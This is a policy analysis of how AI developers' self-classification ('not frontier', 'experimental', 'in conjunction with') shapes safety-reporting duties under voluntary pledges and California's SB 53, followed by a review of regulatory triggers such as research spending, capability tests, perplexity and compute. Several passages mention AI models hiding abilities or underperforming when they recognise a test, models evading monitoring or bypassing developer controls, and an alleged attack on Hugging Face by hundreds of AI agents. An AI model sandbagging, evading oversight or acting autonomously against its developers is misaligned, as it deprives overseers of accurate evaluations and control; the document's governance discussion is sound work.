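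When AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a "system card" or "model card" that describes how they tested it and what risks they found. Before California's law took effect in 2026, American developers did this under voluntary promises. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. The promise covered only models that were overall more powerful than "the current industry frontier".

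On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it said outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not publish a system card for the model because it "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

OpenAI could defend that statement. Its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were stronger overall, and the White House wording did not cover a model behind the leaders. The company's own policy didn't clearly require a card either. The day after the release, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits it to testing models for severe risks and guarding against them. The framework applies to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not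 address. It lists "every frontier model" as an example without defining the term, and leaves doubtful cases to an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI promised to publish results only for "major deployments", which it also did not define.

But the non-frontier label is a poor explanation for why OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1. In February 2025 the company had published one for GPT-4.5, a "research preview" (OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*). The first version of that card also described the model as not a frontier model, a line OpenAI later removed. When it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service because the new model was as good or better at many tasks and much cheaper. The California experts who counted Alibaba's QwQ-32B as a frontier model in March 2025 would probably have counted GPT-4.1 too.

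This was a fair reading of a loose term. It is hard to call it relabelling, because OpenAI had no clear duty to escape. But the label let the company abandon its usual practice without arguing that GPT-4.1 was safe, and critics had no agreed definition to cite against it.

OpenAI made some concessions a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Its head of safety systems still said the model raised different safety questions from a frontier model, but the company opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. In November 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to an earlier system card even for GPT-5.1, a minor update.

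### Gemini 2.5 Pro: "experimental"

Google could not have argued, as OpenAI did, that its model was not at the frontier. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, described the model as Google's "most intelligent model" and the state of the art on many benchmarks. Google instead relied on the name of the release, "Pro Experimental".

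Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model's safety before release and would publish its model card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the missing card broke the 2023 promise and another Google made at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Google called the accusation "inaccurate".

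An experimental stage is reasonable when a company gives a few testers early access to find problems. But Google offered this model to every user of its Gemini app within a week, so its users were in much the same position as customers of a finished product, whatever Google called the release. Under Google's practice, a model that never left the experimental stage would never need a technical report. A recent example was Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

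Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and found its lateness worrisome. In the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By the 9 May version, Google had removed that promise from the passage. It published a full technical report in the summer, when the model became generally available. In that report, Google (2025) wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved significantly in some dangerous areas but had not reached any of the company's "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which it requires extra precautions.

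This was mostly a case of late paperwork. Google never denied that it owed a report, and the White House promise set no deadline, so the company could say it had kept its word. But the label "experimental" helped excuse the delay, and if the tests had found something serious, the public would have learned of it only after months of use. California's law now requires the report by the time of deployment, and a company would find it hard to claim the exception for evaluation when it releases a model to every user of an app.

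### GPT-5.3-Codex: "in conjunction with"

The third dispute arose after California's SB 53 made large developers' safety frameworks enforceable. The law also bars developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow them. The state does not decide what companies should promise in their frameworks, so each company writes many of the terms that trigger its own duties.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. That rating triggers several safeguards. OpenAI adopted those against malicious users, such as monitoring conversations and restricting access to the riskiest abilities. The dispute was over safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its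 developer did not intend.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that it needed them only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. It had published this interpretation with the model, in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). There, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, and that it intended the safeguards to apply when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

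Those three words do appear in the framework, but not in the list of required safeguards. Four passages bear on the question:

| Passage in the framework | Content | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a "high" cybersecurity rating | Requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | Warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
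| Entry on long-range autonomy | Separately calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated "high" in any area | Midas Project |
| Examples of how to show that safeguards are sufficient | Includes the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | Midas Project |

OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards exist to reduce a particular risk, and that the framework describes this risk as depending on autonomy. But if the cybersecurity entry applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to the separate entry on autonomy. The last passage also counts against OpenAI's argument, because it treats a lack of autonomy as something the company can try to prove in its assessment of the safeguards, which suggests that a model without autonomy still needs the assessment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't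 look ambiguous to me".

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this autonomy on these tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier and weaker model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

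The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular gave it a set of realistic attacks with many stages, and it completed none of them. Completing such attacks is close to what the framework means by long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right.

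OpenAI nevertheless treated the two halves of its test differently. It had no definite proof that the model met the "high" standard for cybersecurity, but applied the rating because it could not rule this out. It also could not confidently rule out long-range autonomy, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about both, the framework would have required the safeguards on either reading.

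OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI came close to admitting that it fell short of what was required.

Of the three disputes, this one comes closest to relabelling. OpenAI released the model as planned and explained why its conduct fell outside the rule. The explanation was public and not frivolous, but the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The group also argued that a company that finds its rules unclear should clarify them before a release. OpenAI clarified its rules on the day of the release, too late for anyone outside the company to object beforehand.

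California's attorney general declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and there appeared to be no public finding by early December. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a different event, the July attack on Hugging Face. In the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The safeguards in dispute in February might not have prevented the attack, because they concerned large-scale internal use and the attack came from models under test. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models could use tools.

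### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

OpenAI created part of the ambiguity when it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Until then, autonomy had been one of the main risk categories. The revision moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics because, OpenAI said, it did not yet understand the threat well enough to give it the same scrutiny. Ten months later, the company's defence depended on long-range autonomy, which it had not yet learned to measure.

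In May 2026 OpenAI changed its legal framework under California law to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document describes the middle tier of cyber risk in nearly the same words as the old "high" rating, but it promises "appropriate" measures instead of specific safeguards for any tier. The sentence that the Midas Project relied on in its February complaint is no longer in the legal framework, so a watchdog could not easily repeat that complaint.

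OpenAI had an ordinary reason to write a single document for two legal systems, and the new framework is broader in some ways. It adds risks from manipulation and loss of control, though it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". OpenAI must still publicly justify any material change. But a company that can be fined for breaking a specific promise has a good reason to make vaguer ones. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

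The older framework also has loopholes. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a doubtful model is covered, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations on safeguards. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would meaningfully increase.

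Companies do not always classify themselves leniently. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework and one it had never used before. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had already paused some training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned run on hold. But the Hugging Face attack had by then made a lenient rating much harder to defend, so this is weak evidence of what a company would do without outside scrutiny.

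Letting companies write their own terms has advantages. OpenAI knows far more about its models than California does, and a legislature could not have written the distinctions in OpenAI's framework. Publishing the terms also helped outsiders hold the company to them. The Midas Project could cite a sentence in the framework and a statute, whereas critics of the GPT-4.1 release could only complain that OpenAI had broken with custom.

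The state could keep these advantages and still make the terms harder to reinterpret. Courts often read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. California could treat safety frameworks the same way, holding a developer to the stricter reasonable reading until it published a correction. Companies might respond by promising less, so the state would also need to require some minimum content, such as a named safeguard for each level of risk.

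In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again with its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This time the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. OpenAI might argue that other documents cover the same ground, but checking whether a report exists is much easier than agreeing on what "in conjunction with" was supposed to mean.

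## Triggers proposed in place of training compute

A vague word such as "frontier" lets a company decide for itself whether a rule applies, while an exact compute threshold can miss a capable model that falls below it. Researchers and AI companies have therefore proposed triggers based on how much a company spends, how its models score on tests, how far they are from the best model, or how well they predict text.

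Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the goal of the law, so one law may need several triggers. A duty to assess risks before training needs a trigger that developers can check beforehand, while a duty to report accidents can take effect when an accident happens. In the yearly review of its definitions, California also considers whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. The history of nonbank banks suggests also considering how much a company would have to give up to avoid the law.

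### Research spending

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate companies instead of individual models. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of the danger depends on what a company does across all its models, such as how it guards their weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, with contributions from Ball and Ramakrishnan, similarly recommends auditing whole companies, partly because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

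Under a trigger based on research spending, a company would calculate its own total, but financial auditors already check most large companies' accounts. A developer that cut its research to avoid the rule would soon fall behind its competitors. The trigger would also cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which SB 53's revenue test misses.

Relabelling would be easier, because developers use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Suppose a law covered companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a developer spends $400 million on researchers and $1.2 billion on chips. The law applies if the developer attributes 60% of the chip costs to research, for a total of $1.12 billion, but not if it attributes 45%, for a total of $940 million. A regulator would need rules for dividing such costs and for combining the spending of affiliates and partners.

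Research spending is also a loose proxy for danger. A carmaker with a large self-driving programme could exceed the limit, while a small company that distilled a rival's model could stay far below it.

### A list of signatories: the White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 avoids the problem of definition because it is voluntary and covers the companies that signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as an agreement by developers to establish safety standards and best practices, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

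A company on such a list cannot argue that it falls outside a technical term, and officials don't have to count anything. But a company can stay off the list by not signing, and the list omits new developers until someone asks them to join. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among the six. Signatories can still dispute what they promised, as OpenAI did with the Midas Project over three words in a safety framework.

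Congress could make a list compulsory by naming companies in a statute, as it did with TikTok and its owner in 2024. The companies would probably sue, and Congress would have to amend the law whenever the industry changed. A definition that an agency applies each year to produce a public list would be easier to maintain.

### Tested capability

Legislators mostly worry about what models can do, so a test result is the most direct trigger. A law might cover any model that can carry out a multistage cyberattack without human help. It would cover a small distilled model that passed the test but not a very large one that failed.

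Usually the developer runs the tests, although a government institute or an outside auditor could. A developer can get a low result without obviously cheating by giving the model few attempts, little time or no tools. It can also train a model to hide an ability, as in the password experiments that Yew and colleagues cite. A model that recognises a test might also underperform without anyone's instruction. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of evaluations.

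Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest a remedy in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Auditors would read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer has concealed. This would require far more access than companies usually give outsiders. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, capability triggers are much more useful for correcting developers' careless mistakes than for exposing deception.

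Legislators would also have to set a legal threshold for test results. One option is a score that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum compares the index to IQ, because modelling choices determine how far apart the scores are. The meaning of a limit of 150 could therefore change if the index's makers changed their method. A pass or fail on one dangerous task would be easier to interpret, but it would also be easier for a developer to train a model to fail that task than to lower its results on many.

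### Within a year of the best model

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best one by a year or less. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so the definition doesn't need amending every few years, and it always covers the leading developer.

The rising cut-off also releases older models. Suppose the best score on some index is 170 today and rises by 15 points a year. The cut-off is now about 155 and will reach 170 in a year. Soon after, today's best model will fall outside the definition, although it will be as useful to an attacker as it is now. The definition suits the paper's purpose of deciding which companies need the closest audits. It suits a law about dangerous abilities less well, unless the law adds a fixed minimum that keeps older dangerous models covered.

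Somebody also has to measure the gap, and a developer near the boundary could claim to be 13 months behind by choosing the tests on which its model does worst. The gap also depends on whether the state of the art includes unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently published results for three unreleased internal models. If a regulator counted such models, the leaders would look further ahead and more of their competitors would fall outside the law.

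A developer can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify, since that depends partly on what its competitors do. The EU's test also compares a model with the most advanced ones, but its compute presumption lets most developers find out early.

### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman favoured measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

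Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The usual score is the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 to the four tokens of a text. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is 3.22 ÷ 4 = 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

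OpenAI tests its models on computer code that it kept out of their training, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but wrote that he did not know what they would be.

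A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold. A developer that trains more efficiently can build a better model while staying below a compute threshold, but that model would normally also predict text better and so have lower perplexity. The developer can also estimate the perplexity in advance, because researchers understand fairly well how it improves with scale.

OpenAI's proposal is still far from a usable rule. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to developers that broke the rules. As long as each company measures its own models on its own data, the proposal is another form of self-classification.

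The scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. In the example above, the total of 3.22 came from four tokens. If another developer's model predicted the same text equally well but divided it into five tokens, its score would be 3.22 ÷ 5 = 0.64. It would seem to have passed OpenAI's next milestone without predicting anything better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so their scores per token are not comparable. An independent tester could largely solve this by testing every model on the same text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build such a shared test fairly easily.

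Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. A milder version would also work. Suppose a model that would otherwise score 0.70 assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to 1% of the test tokens. Each of those tokens contributes 11.5 to the total, and the score becomes 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 11.5 = 0.81. The model would then score worse than the one that made the mathematical discoveries.

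An auditor would probably notice a missing letter, but would find it harder to judge a developer that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, or used data that happened to worsen the score, because either choice could have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think auditors would catch the worst manipulation and developers could improve the standard over time.

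### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only the initial stage of training, and leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026):

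| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 differs little from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason at length.

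Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily worsen their scores without weakening their models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The third is that a limit on the first stage would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds a related concern from Anthropic that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

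Kaplan works for a competitor that the limit would restrict, but the losses in the table come from OpenAI, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after the first stage of training. Pachocki also proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", so the objection is strongest against a limit that uses perplexity alone. Kaplan wants to add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. This combination would be harder to escape if exceeding any one limit triggered the restrictions. If a model had to exceed all of them, a developer could escape by staying under whichever limit was easiest, as the nonbank banks did.

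### Compute as a first filter

Developers plan their training compute in advance, so a compute threshold can require a risk assessment before training starts, which no test of a finished model can do. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), argues that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but that developers often discover them only after training or even after release. By then someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, since few companies can afford the largest runs.

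Compute is also easier to check than ability, at least in principle. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU's rules nor President Biden's 2023 order set up an independent way to verify the figures developers report. A customer can also divide a training run among several cloud companies, none of which sees the total. Counters built into the chips could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

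The link between compute and capability has weakened as well. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* reports that researchers can predict how a model's score on its initial training will improve with scale, but find it much harder to predict its performance on practical tasks. Belfield's argument assumed that compute would keep driving progress, and he accepted that significant improvements in algorithms would make the argument much weaker.

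On the same day as Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including models that had advanced the frontier, and that many were far below that figure, according to 机器之心. If McCandlish's totals include the reinforcement learning that California counts, most of the 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California or New York law, and Anthropic did not have to distil or split any model to keep them below the threshold. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models passed the threshold, but the duty to publish a report before release applies only to models above it.

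The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the presumption would then not cover some of the most capable models. Ansari reports that some researchers have recommended this increase.

Training compute can still work as a first filter if the threshold is low enough to cover developers who train capable models with less compute. A low threshold will also cover many harmless models, so the first duties should be light, such as notifying the regulator and running a standard set of tests. The regulator could then use the test results to decide which developers face heavier duties. It would also need the power to test a model below the threshold when there was evidence that the model was unusually capable.
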